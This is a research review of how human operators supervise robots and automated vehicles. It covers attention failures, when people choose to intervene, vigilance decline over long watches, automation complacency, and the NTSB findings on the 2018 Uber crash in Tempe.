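With the joystick, people kept checking the gripper against the rock or the platform. With gaze assistance, they looked much less at the gripper and more at where the rock was going. This pattern appeared at all three alert levels. The alerts were spoken, in line with multiple resource theory, so people could answer them without looking away from the arm.

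Alerts still slowed the work. When people could put the rock anywhere on the platform, joystick users took 12 percent longer with simple alerts and 20 percent longer with emergency alerts. With gaze assistance, the increases were 2 and 7 percent. Averaged over all conditions, alerts slowed joystick control about 8 percent more than gaze-assisted control, with a confidence interval of 1 to 15 percent. However, emergency alerts slowed precise joystick placement by only 3 percent, less than simple alerts did.

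Participants answered the alerts with about the same accuracy under both kinds of control. They took about 12 percent longer to answer the emergency alerts, but this may only reflect the time needed to choose the right button. The scores can't show how much workload the alerts added, because participants rated each kind of control once, after all the trials.

Gaze assistance made precise placement worse, raising the average error from 2.4 to 4.1 centimetres and the number of rocks that missed the square from 9 to 18 out of 144. Joystick users could watch the gripper and correct it until they let go of the rock. He et al. suggest letting operators switch to manual control for the last part of a precise job.

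Looking at the gripper less was sensible in this simulation, because the software knew exactly where each rock was. It could be risky with a real arm, because a rock can slip from the gripper during transport, and people with gaze assistance spent only 8 percent of their looking time on the gripper.

### Missing what is in plain view

An operator watching the right feed can still miss something obvious because of inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible but unexpected thing while concentrating on something else. In an experiment Simons and Chabris published in 1999, people watched a video of two teams passing basketballs and counted the passes by the team in white. A woman in a gorilla suit walked in, stopped, thumped her chest and walked off after nine seconds on screen. Half of the viewers missed her, according to Lumen Learning's *Failures of Awareness*. *The Dynamic and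 Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* reports that 46 percent of viewers missed the unexpected event across the whole study, which also used a woman with an umbrella.

Researchers disagree about what people experience when they fail to report an unexpected object. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* challenges the use of inattentional blindness experiments to argue that awareness requires attention. The dispute matters less for a robot supervisor, because a fault that the operator half-saw and did not report is still a miss.

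Watching security cameras is closer to a robot operator's work than counting passes. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, gave a camera-monitoring task to 84 infantry personnel and 87 civilians. Overall, 66 percent failed to notice a conspicuous, continuing event in the part of the scene they were attending to. When the event was irrelevant to their task, 79 percent missed it. So an operator checking whether a robot has picked the right cup could overlook smoke in the same picture.

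Training probably reduces inattentional blindness but doesn't eliminate it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a simulated traffic stop in which about 58 percent of police trainees missed a gun on a car's dashboard, compared with 33 percent of experienced officers. A recent surprise doesn't fully prevent it either. The Psychonomic Society's *Wide awake and seeing nothing* describes an experiment by Ward and Scholl in which almost a third of those who missed a first unexpected object also missed a later one, even though the researchers had repeatedly asked about unexpected objects in between.

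What operators are looking for also affects what else they notice. *How not to be Seen* found that people notice an unexpected object more often when it resembles the things they are attending to. An operator searching drone video for orange life jackets might be more likely to notice an orange warning light than a dark oil slick.

### Changes that happen during a distraction

Change blindness is the failure to notice a change, typically because another visual disturbance happens at the same moment. Movement on an otherwise still screen tends to draw an operator's gaze. If a window closes or a light flashes at the same time, that may draw their gaze instead, and they may have to remember the old picture to notice the difference.

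Durlach (2004) tested whether people noticed icons moving on a military map. They detected 79 percent of changes in an icon's position when nothing else happened, but only 37 percent when a distraction, such as a closing window, coincided with the change. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) cite this result in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* and extend the test to robot supervision.

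In a study by Parasuraman and colleagues, sixteen people supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot during five-minute missions. They identified targets from the drone, helped the robot past obstacles and answered radio messages. They also had to press the space bar whenever they saw an icon on the map jump two grid squares, which happened eight times per mission.

Participants noticed 35 percent of the jumps that happened while they were working on the drone's targets. They noticed 13 percent when a jump coincided with a flashing status bar, which signaled that the ground robot had stopped. The flash may not explain the whole drop, because it also gave participants a new task. Even without the flash, they noticed fewer jumps when they had more work: 42 percent when the drone found ten targets and 28 percent when it found 20.

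In a second experiment, software took over identifying the drone's targets halfway through some missions, and people then noticed more changes. The benefit was larger when the software switched on only for people who had been missing changes than when it switched on for everyone. This difference is hard to interpret because, in the harder missions, everyone missed enough changes to get the software's help either way.

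### The low-battery alert

The clearest example of a narrowed gaze comes from an experiment with a real robot. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011), French defence staff drove a ground robot by video and had to read a message on a target. While they were trying to read it, the experimenters triggered a low-battery alert. The battery icon turned orange, the words "Low battery" appeared, the control mode flashed twice, and the mission panel changed to "Back to base". The robot then started to drive home by itself.

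Eight of the 12 people in the control group kept trying to read the target. The robot's behaviour surprised them, but they said they had noticed neither the low-battery alert, which they had all practised dealing with in training, nor the other changes on the screen. After the alert, the control group spent 91 percent of its looking time on the video. In SEEV's terms, the video was changing constantly and mattered to the task, so a small orange icon elsewhere on the screen was unlikely to draw their gaze.

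For 11 other people, the station hid the video for one second when the alert began, then showed an explanation in its place for three seconds. The video then returned with the explanation still over it for another three seconds. All 11 noticed the low battery, and ten let the robot return. The other knowingly carried on, believing the battery would last. An exact test on the numbers who noticed gives a p-value of about 0.001, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even in groups this small.

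The experiment doesn't show that hiding the video was necessary. The second group also got an explanation where they were already looking, which might have worked just as well over live video. Dehais and colleagues argue that adding information is not enough if the operator can't stop concentrating on the current task. In the first second, before any explanation appeared, nine of the 11 moved their eyes away from the blank area, five of them to the battery gauge. This supports the argument, but a third group that saw the explanation over uninterrupted video would have tested it directly. Hiding the video is also risky, so the researchers stopped the robot during that time and recommend the method only when ordinary alerts have failed.

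## Which signs make an operator step in?

An operator who sees that a robot is in difficulty still has to decide whether it needs help. Stalls, slips and collisions usually prompt people to step in, sometimes before the robot has had a reasonable chance to recover. People are much less likely to correct a robot that is moving smoothly but doing the wrong thing.

### Noticing trouble and deciding to act

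Operators can notice a problem and still do nothing. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024) describes pilot experiments with a robot that listens to people talk. Remote operators could take over the conversation whenever they thought it was breaking down, but nearly half never did, even after long silences. The researchers suspected that the operators were unused to the system or felt that interrupting was rude. Anyone counting takeovers would conclude that the operators missed these silences, although some had probably noticed them.

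*MILE* (2025), a method for training robots from human corrections, models the decision to step in as depending on what the operator expects the robot to do next and how much effort intervening takes. Two operators who see the same stall may therefore act differently if only one expects the robot to back out by itself.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) adds the time people take to act. In its model, a person gives each of the robot's recent actions a cost, c, and steps in when the total over the last w moments exceeds a threshold, α:

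c(t) + c(t − 1) + … + c(t − w + 1) > α

Suppose the person adds up how bad the robot's behavior has seemed over the last 10 seconds and steps in when the total exceeds 5. A stalled robot might add 1 per second, so the person acts in the sixth second. A robot driving down a tunnel it has already mapped might add only 0.1 per second. That total never exceeds 1, so the person never acts, however long the detour lasts. The researchers built this model to train robots, and it is an assumption about how people behave rather than a measurement.

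When a robot stalls, waiting is often better than stepping in at once. If four stalls in five clear up within 20 seconds and freeing a robot takes 60 seconds, an operator who always steps in at once spends 60 seconds per stall. One who waits 20 seconds first spends an average of 12 seconds per stall on rescues, though the robot loses an extra 20 seconds in the one stall in five that needs help. Waiting that long is a mistake if the robot is in immediate danger, such as sliding towards a ditch.

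Stepping in can also make things worse. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, interviewed an expert operator of search-and-rescue robots who recalled taking over in a cave because the team did not trust the software. The robots rolled over and damaged their hardware. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends that when a learning robot makes a serious error, the operator let it explore on its own until the attempt times out, and guide it from the start only after five failures in a row.

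### Novices, experts and four tunnels

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, January 2026) provides the most direct evidence on who steps in and when. In this study at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, 27 staff and doctoral students supervised a simulated tracked robot in four unfamiliar tunnels, where it had to explore as much ground as possible within a time limit. Participants watched its camera feeds, its status and a 3D map that grew as the robot moved and showed its planned path.

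Participants could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint (a spot on the map for the robot to drive to). The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they stepped in. The run then ended, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done with the waypoint.

Each tunnel contained a planned failure. In three tunnels the robot got stuck, once in a narrow passage, once at a dead end, and once near an obstacle after struggling with a slope. Jiang and colleagues measured each person's timing against a baseline, the moment the robot had been stuck for 10 seconds. They took the 10-second figure from the scenario designers.

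| Group (Jiang and colleagues) | People | Timing of intervention | Area covered, compared with the robot alone | Confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 11 | Earliest | No significant difference (p = 0.13) | 7.0 (7 answered) |
| Intermediate | 11 | Later | Greater | 4.2 (7 answered) |
| Experienced | 5 | Later | Greater | 6.8 (5 answered) |

Novices acted on obvious signs, mentioning that the robot had stopped, was close to a wall or was returning to areas it had already covered. More experienced participants waited longer before stepping in. One intermediate participant gave a robot stuck against a wall 10 to 20 seconds because it sometimes freed itself. An experienced participant stepped in because the robot was navigating inefficiently, but thought afterwards that it might have corrected itself.

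The groups also differed in what they told the robot to do. Most people placed the waypoint near the robot, but experts pointed it away from the trouble. In the first tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage.

Novices' interventions brought no measurable gain, yet novices were about as confident as experts. Intermediates were the least confident, perhaps because they knew enough to see what could go wrong. However, eight of the 27 participants, all novices or intermediates, gave no confidence rating. If less confident people were less likely to answer, the true novice average would be lower.

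### The robot that kept moving

In the third tunnel, the robot had no serious problem until late in the mission, when it reached a junction and chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants recognised the mistake and corrected it. The robot was still driving along a planned path, so operators could notice the mistake only by comparing its route with the map.

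This was also the only tunnel where the robot covered more ground alone than it did after people intervened. Jiang and colleagues suggest that autonomy can be the better choice when a task closely matches the robot's programming. But the experiment's design may also explain the result. The statistics imply that everyone stepped in on every run, and each run ended when they did, so anyone who stepped in before the junction never saw the wrong turn. The participant who gave the robot 10 to 20 seconds against a wall was describing this tunnel. The result therefore probably reflects both people who watched the robot take the wrong tunnel and missed the error, and people who had already used their one intervention on a minor delay.

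### How strong is the CSIRO result?

Five experts are too few to represent experts in general, and the researchers sorted people into groups by self-reported experience only after the study. The analysis also treats every run as if it came from a different person. The 27 people and four tunnels gave 108 runs, and the analysis has 96 residual degrees of freedom, which is 108 minus the 12 combinations of group and tunnel. But someone who is impatient in one tunnel is likely to be impatient in the next.

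The test of expertise should have 24 degrees of freedom, from 27 people in three groups. Its F statistic, which was 5.35 for timing, should also shrink:

corrected F ≈ reported F ÷ (1 + 3r)

Here r is the correlation between one person's timings in different tunnels. A correlation of only about 0.2 would lower F to 3.3 and raise the p-value just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. For waypoint position, F is 3.40 before allowing for any correlation, so that result would be borderline even if r were zero.

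The comparison with the robot alone is weaker still. Its degrees of freedom imply one robot-alone run per tunnel, or four in total. Finding no difference with so few runs doesn't show that novices didn't help. The gains for the other two groups are also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for them, but the overall test gave 0.036, which is too weak to produce such small values in the same analysis.

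Every tunnel contained a fault, so the experiment couldn't measure a false-alarm rate and can't show whether novices differed in sensitivity or only in response criterion. Participants could also intervene only once, whereas on a real shift a novice who acted too soon could try again.

I would still expect novices to act earlier in a larger study, because their explanations fit the timings.

### Faults that look like normal work

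When a gripper closes on air, the robot's work is interrupted, so anyone watching can see that something has failed. To notice the mistake when the gripper smoothly picks up the wrong object, the operator has to remember what the robot was supposed to do. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of fault in an online experiment with 326 people, using a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic water bottle in a bin.

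Before and after watching one video, each person bet $2 on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Violette and colleagues combined each bet and its confidence rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

| What the robot did (Violette and colleagues) | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
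| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 |
| Put the bottle in the bin | +1.31 |

About 30 people saw each video, and the differences among the five failures were statistically borderline (p = 0.034, or 0.068 after correcting for multiple tests). The pattern is still informative because people seem to have excused the thermos and stapler failures for different reasons.

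Of the people who saw the thermos go into the bin, 42 percent said that the robot had succeeded, although the bottle was still on the table. Hardly anyone made that error with the stapler. Yet only 3 of the 30 people who saw the stapler video gave the failure as a reason for their next bet, compared with 14 of 30 after the failed grip. One wrote that the robot was capable but might not pick up the right item. These people had noticed the fault but judged that it was weak evidence about the robot's ability. That may be a fair judgement of its grip, but an operator who reasons this way could let the robot make the same mistake again.

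In one study, participants placed bets but could not stop the robot, so the bets show their confidence in it, not whether they would have stepped in. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people could say "stop" when a robot began a mistaken action. On average, they said it about 0.9 seconds sooner when the robot's eyes showed what it was attending to than when it had ordinary eyes. A display that shows the robot's next target could give a remote operator a similar early sign.

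AI supervisors may have similar trouble with wrong targets. In *Body and Soul* (2026), an AI model supervising a robot rescued 6 of 20 runs that had failed because of a wrong target, compared with 5 of 9 that had failed because of errors in order or progress. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. The model also raised an apparent false alarm when it told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn.

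An operator who is busy with another robot can miss even a complete stop. One expert interviewed by Robinson and colleagues had no direct way of knowing that a robot had a motor fault, and found out only after returning to that robot and seeing that it hadn't moved.

### Search missions with and without an operator

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which teams of robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as ropes, helmets and mannequins. Robinson and colleagues recreated it on an outdoor course in Brisbane to find out what operators add. Two experts, each with about 100 earlier runs, took part in twelve 30-minute missions with three or four robots. In half of the missions, the operator could redirect or drive the robots. In the other half, the robots explored alone and the operator only confirmed the objects they reported.

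Each mission had 16 objects to find. The counts below come from the mission logs.

| Course and operator (Robinson and colleagues) | Found with operator control | Found by robots exploring alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |

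Robinson and colleagues report totals of 90 and 81. The second total seems to include two objects that the operator confirmed after time ran out. Either way, most of the gap comes from one pair of missions, in which an obstacle narrowed a passage and the robots exploring alone failed to reach much of the course beyond it. The two arrangements had similar totals on the other five pairs. This suggests that an operator adds little on an easy course but a great deal when the robots get stuck, although one pair of missions is weak evidence for the second point.

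With operator control, the robots also covered about 11 percent more ground. Two emergency stops or similar safety events occurred with operator control and three without, too few to show a difference. Operators drove the robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission. They mostly set priorities, for example by sending a robot to an area the others had missed. Their reasons for stepping in included saving time, getting a robot through a tight gap and keeping it off dangerous ground.

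Directing robots took operators' attention away from the search. They took an average of 103 seconds to look at a newly detected object when they were also directing robots, and 68 seconds when they were not. They also rated the work as more demanding when they were directing robots. Robinson and colleagues had not told operators to review objects quickly, so the delay may partly reflect the operators' own priorities. One operator admitted to leaving the worrying to the safety staff, because they followed each robot on foot. An operator without that backup might step in sooner.

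### How quickly people react to an error

A person's face can show surprise well before they say or do anything. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2022), 23 people watched a robot arm drop a box of pasta that they believed they had taught it to unpack. Their faces changed, on average, 0.5 seconds after the drop became unmistakable. Two showed no visible reaction, but both later said they had seen the error.

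Spoken reports take much longer. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025), 28 people built a bench and packed boxes with a robot that made planned mistakes. When the robot relied on people to report its errors, it learned of them after an average of 11.2 seconds in the building task and 6.7 seconds in the packing task. Another version also watched for facial reactions and listened for remarks such as "you missed it", then asked whether things were going well. It detected errors after 9.0 and 4.8 seconds, partly because participants reported errors sooner to the robot that asked questions.

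In the packing task, the version without these additions registered 92 percent of the errors that participants later said they had noticed. For the rest, either participants said nothing or the software failed to understand them. One participant had not planned to report an error because the robot might not be able to fix it, and another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it was wrong. The percentage excludes any errors that nobody noticed.

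Reactions were slower outside the laboratory. In Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), *Signal or 'Noise'*, a coffee-making robot served 49 people in a university corridor over three weeks. People reacted to 42 of its 43 errors, after an average of 18.8 seconds. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so a few very slow reactions probably raised the average a lot. People were using their phones at some point in 38 percent of the visits. Timing also started at the first moment when someone could have recognised the error, whereas in the pasta experiment it started when the error was certain, so the two averages exaggerate the difference between the laboratory and the corridor.

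People physically helped the coffee robot after 44 percent of errors. Sometimes they helped incorrectly and caused a new error, which they blamed on the robot. Some also mistook normal behaviour, such as the robot's intentionally firm grip on cups, for a fault.

All these people stood near the robot and had a better view than most remote operators do. *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to remote work. It recorded 25 people's faces as they watched videos of robots and humans, some of which showed failures, and trained software to recognise a reaction to failure. But the examples included a robot falling over while playing football, which is easy to notice. An operator's face is unlikely to reveal a wrong turn they haven't noticed.

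### What training changes

Operators seem to learn to wait as they gain experience. The experienced people in the tunnel study gave the robot longer before stepping in, and the two experts in Brisbane said that watching missions they could not interrupt had increased their trust in the software. One of them concluded that the robots had covered a course faster on their own, and recommended that new operators start by watching them. Neither study trained people and then tested them, so it is also possible that patient people are more likely to become experts.

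Watching successful missions could teach a novice which stalls clear up without help. It could also teach them to expect every problem to clear up, which would make them slower to act on wrong turns too. Practice would probably work better if it included robots pursuing the wrong goal, some runs with no fault, and feedback on both missed faults and false alarms.

An operator's threshold for stepping in can still vary after long practice. One of the Brisbane experts felt more need to intervene on a day when trouble with the robots had put him in a bad mood, but he wasn't sure whether the mood or the harder course was responsible.

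## Why do operators miss events during long, quiet watches?

An operator's readiness to act can change within a shift as well as from day to day. When little happens for a long time, people detect fewer of the events that do occur. This is partly because they have been watching for so long, but also because the events are rare and because people stop checking a machine that nearly always works.

### Mackworth's clock

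In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find how long airborne radar operators should stay on watch. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth built. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank white face, one step per second, and had to report whenever it skipped a step. This happened 12 times in every 20 minutes, or about once in 100 steps.

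People missed many more skips after the first half-hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the session. Those who took a 30-minute break at that point recovered fully. This decline became known as the vigilance decrement, and its size varies a lot. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces results from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. In two of them, detections fell from around 70 percent to just over 50 percent within 80 to 120 minutes. In the third, they fell from about 85 to 75 percent. People also react more slowly to the events they do catch.

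### What declines

An operator who reports fewer faults late in a watch may have become less able to detect them (lower sensitivity) or may need stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter response criterion). Researchers have disagreed about the cause since 1963, when one pair attributed the decline to the criterion and another to sensitivity.

By 1977, according to Klein and Feltmate's history, people's criterion for reporting an event looked like the main cause of misses. It almost always became stricter during a watch, while sensitivity, the ability to tell events from non-events, usually held steady and dropped by about 20 percent when it fell. Parasuraman found in 1979 that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with their memory of a normal one. But in 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity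 fell in most of them.

Some of that loss may be an artefact. Suppose an operator catches 16 of 20 faults in the first hour and 12 of 20 in the fourth, with no false alarms in 100 normal clips in either hour. The formula for d′ can't use a false-alarm rate of zero, so a researcher might count half a false alarm instead, a rate of 0.005:

first hour: d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.005) = 0.84 + 2.58 = 3.42

fourth hour: d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.005) = 0.25 + 2.58 = 2.83

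Sensitivity seems to have fallen by 0.59. But an operator who had only become more reluctant to report events could produce the same counts, because false alarms can't fall below zero.

Thomson and colleagues made this argument in 2016 and tested it by asking people to report words for four-legged animals. Words for other animals drew more false alarms than words for ordinary objects did. When the researchers compared responses to the two kinds of animal words, they found that the criterion became stricter over time but sensitivity did not fall. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real, but think that dismissing every reported loss of sensitivity goes too far.

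Operators can also miss a fault because they briefly stop paying attention. These lapses reduce both hits and false alarms, because someone who looks away or daydreams reports nothing. In a 2021 experiment, McCarley and Yamani found evidence for lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. When other researchers applied the same method to a larger dataset, they found evidence for lapses instead of lower sensitivity.

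Most robot faults don't occur every few seconds, so the bigger problems for people who watch robots are probably a stricter criterion (needing more evidence before reporting a fault) and lapses of attention. A sharper picture would do little to fix either problem.

### Worn out or bored

Psychologists also disagree about why vigilance declines. According to overload theories, which *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) reviews, watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. According to underload theories, watching demands so little that people start to respond automatically and think about other things.

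*HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* (2024) points out that these theories make opposite predictions. If watching exhausts people, performance should decline more steeply on harder tasks, but if it bores them, the steeper decline should come on easier ones. There is evidence for both. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) describes experiments in which performance fell more when people had to hold more in working memory. But people who report more mindlessness do worse at watching for rare targets, which fits boredom better.

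Resource-control theory combines the two. It holds that mental resources don't run out, but people gradually lose control over how they use them, and mind-wandering takes up a growing share. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) supports one part of the theory, that people's control over their attention declines alongside their vigilance.

Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, contrast two explanations for lapses in vigilance, with different implications for drone operators. Hancock blames dull laboratory displays, which bore people and leave them with no sense of control. In his view, a real control station need not share these flaws. Warm and colleagues blame automation itself, because it turns operators into monitors however good the display is. Warm's group found a vigilance decrement in a 2005 drone study.

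Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will cover every case. An operator comparing six busy camera feeds could well tire, while the mind of one watching parked robots at four in the morning is more likely to wander.

### Rare faults

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) summarises a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. If their sensitivity was the same in both cases, their criterion, c, rose by about 0.95, a large shift.

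Sensitivity seems to change little. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 29 publications, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe the stricter criterion as a consistent finding. They add that radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices. People probably become more reluctant to report a target because they learn to expect few, and Craig argued in 1978 that this also explains much of the vigilance decrement.

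Feedback can make the effect worse. When targets are rare, a person who is told the result of every decision mostly learns that "nothing there" was correct, and grows more reluctant to report anything. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watching for hazards in moving road scenes became more reluctant to report rare ones only when they received feedback.

A recent experiment points to a different cause, mind-wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10 percent of the displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind-wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect,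 the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

That result needs to be replicated because each person saw only one target rate, and the statistical models gave each person their own baseline accuracy, which could have hidden some of the effect of rarity. Participants also received no feedback, and people are least likely to develop a stricter criterion for reporting targets without it.

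These numbers don't transfer directly to robots. Someone searching pictures has to answer every time, while a robot operator can go an hour without responding to anything, which gives attention more chance to drift. But a stalled robot stays stalled, so the operator has many chances to notice it. How rare events are also varies between jobs. The operators in Manila who watch shop robots step in about once every ten minutes, but a serious collision might occur once in several years.

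The direction of the effect probably carries over, since it appeared in moving road scenes. Feedback on the job may strengthen it, because operators learn when a check was needless but may never hear about a missed fault that caused no damage.

### Four hours with four vehicles

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was much closer to a robot operator's shift. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), people supervised unmanned vehicles for four hours with very little to do. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) describes the sessions in more detail, with slightly different figures.

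Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The software planned the routes and prompted them to decide on a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Four targets were hidden on the map, and one became detectable each hour. Participants sat three to a room, with snacks, magazines, their phones and the internet. The researchers filmed them and classified every moment as directed attention (only watching or using the display), divided attention (watching while doing something else) or distraction (not watching).

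| Rank (Hart) | Directed | Divided | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 4 | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| 5 | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| 6 | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| Average of all 30 people | 34% | 22% | 44% |

Operators' directed attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off, but Cummings and colleagues report that reaction times to the system's prompts generally got shorter. A prompt is easier to notice than an unannounced fault because it signals when to respond.

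The second-best performer spent about two hours in a political argument with another participant. He turned back to his display about 42 times an hour, and Cummings and colleagues scored him only 1 percent below the winner. The woman he was arguing with turned to a project on her laptop at these moments, and she was not among the top performers. How often people checked their displays may therefore have mattered more than how long they were distracted.

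The experiment suggests that some people can be distracted for long periods and still do well at this task. It doesn't support the MIT News report that operators performed better with a little distraction, because it had no group without distractions. Across all participants, more directed attention went with better scores in finding and destroying targets, although the correlation was modest (0.37) and only marginally significant (p = 0.056).

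Looking only every 86 seconds also did little harm in this task, because a hidden target stayed on the map until someone found it. An operator who checked that rarely would usually be too late to catch a hazard that develops in five seconds.

People also made work for themselves. The mission required them to be busy for only 1.9 percent of the session, about four and a half minutes, but on average they were busy for 11.4 percent, or 27 minutes. They revised plans and ordered searches that nobody had asked for. Those who did more of this found and destroyed targets sooner, but their vehicles tracked targets less well because the interruptions disrupted the automatic plan.

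### When the robot usually gets it right

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system rarely fails. It leads to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which an operator who hasn't been following the machine loses situation awareness and has to work out what is happening before taking over. Boredom can also cause poor monitoring, but busy operators can be complacent too, when they give all their attention to the robots that seem to need it.

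The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reviews evidence of complacency from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Complacency is also lower when the task is simple.

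A more reliable robot can be safer even if its operator catches a smaller share of its failures. Suppose a robot fails 100 times a month and its operator catches 90 of the failures. After an upgrade it fails 10 times a month, and the operator, now less watchful, catches 6. The detection rate has dropped from 90 to 60 percent, but missed failures have fallen from 10 to 4. The danger is that a company will assume the operator still catches 90 percent and remove other safeguards as a result.

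### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat, where she had a better view than any camera feed would have given a remote operator.

According to the NTSB, a television show was streaming to her phone for the entire trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward where she had put the phone. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no activity.

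| Seconds before impact (NTSB) | Car's software | Safety operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
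| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer left |

The car travelled almost 100 metres during the five seconds the operator was looking down. Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of the pedestrian's earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The system showed the operator none of this uncertainty. Her tablet displayed the route and the car's progress, and had not prompted her to do anything for 19 minutes. The only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, less time than people need to react to something they see.

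Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. In effect, it gave the software a strict response criterion and relied on the operator to catch what the software missed. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

The company had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving, partly because Volvo's radar and the company's radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

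Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in each car to record unusual events. Uber then gave that job to the person in the driver's seat, who had to look away from the road to do it. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules this way. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

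The NTSB calls her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. One crash can't prove what caused a person's behaviour, but the timing gives this explanation some support. The show was already streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention didn't simply fade during this watch. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and may have learned to expect little trouble. That is too few trips to show that the car was safe. Even if none of them had included a dangerous failure, they would rule out only a failure rate above about 4 percent per trip, at the usual 95 percent confidence.

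### What helps

Laboratory experiments provide good support for breaks. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a 30-minute break, and much shorter pauses may be enough. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, which Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both the drop in detections and the slowing of reactions. Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of driving. An earlier break would not have prevented the Tempe crash, though, because the operator had been on the road for only 39 minutes and had been distracted from the start.

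Rotating operators between tasks could provide the same relief without idle time, but each incoming operator has to learn what every robot is doing. Half-hour turns might therefore suit someone watching one drone better than someone watching 50 shop robots. A short overlap between the outgoing and incoming operators would make the change safer.

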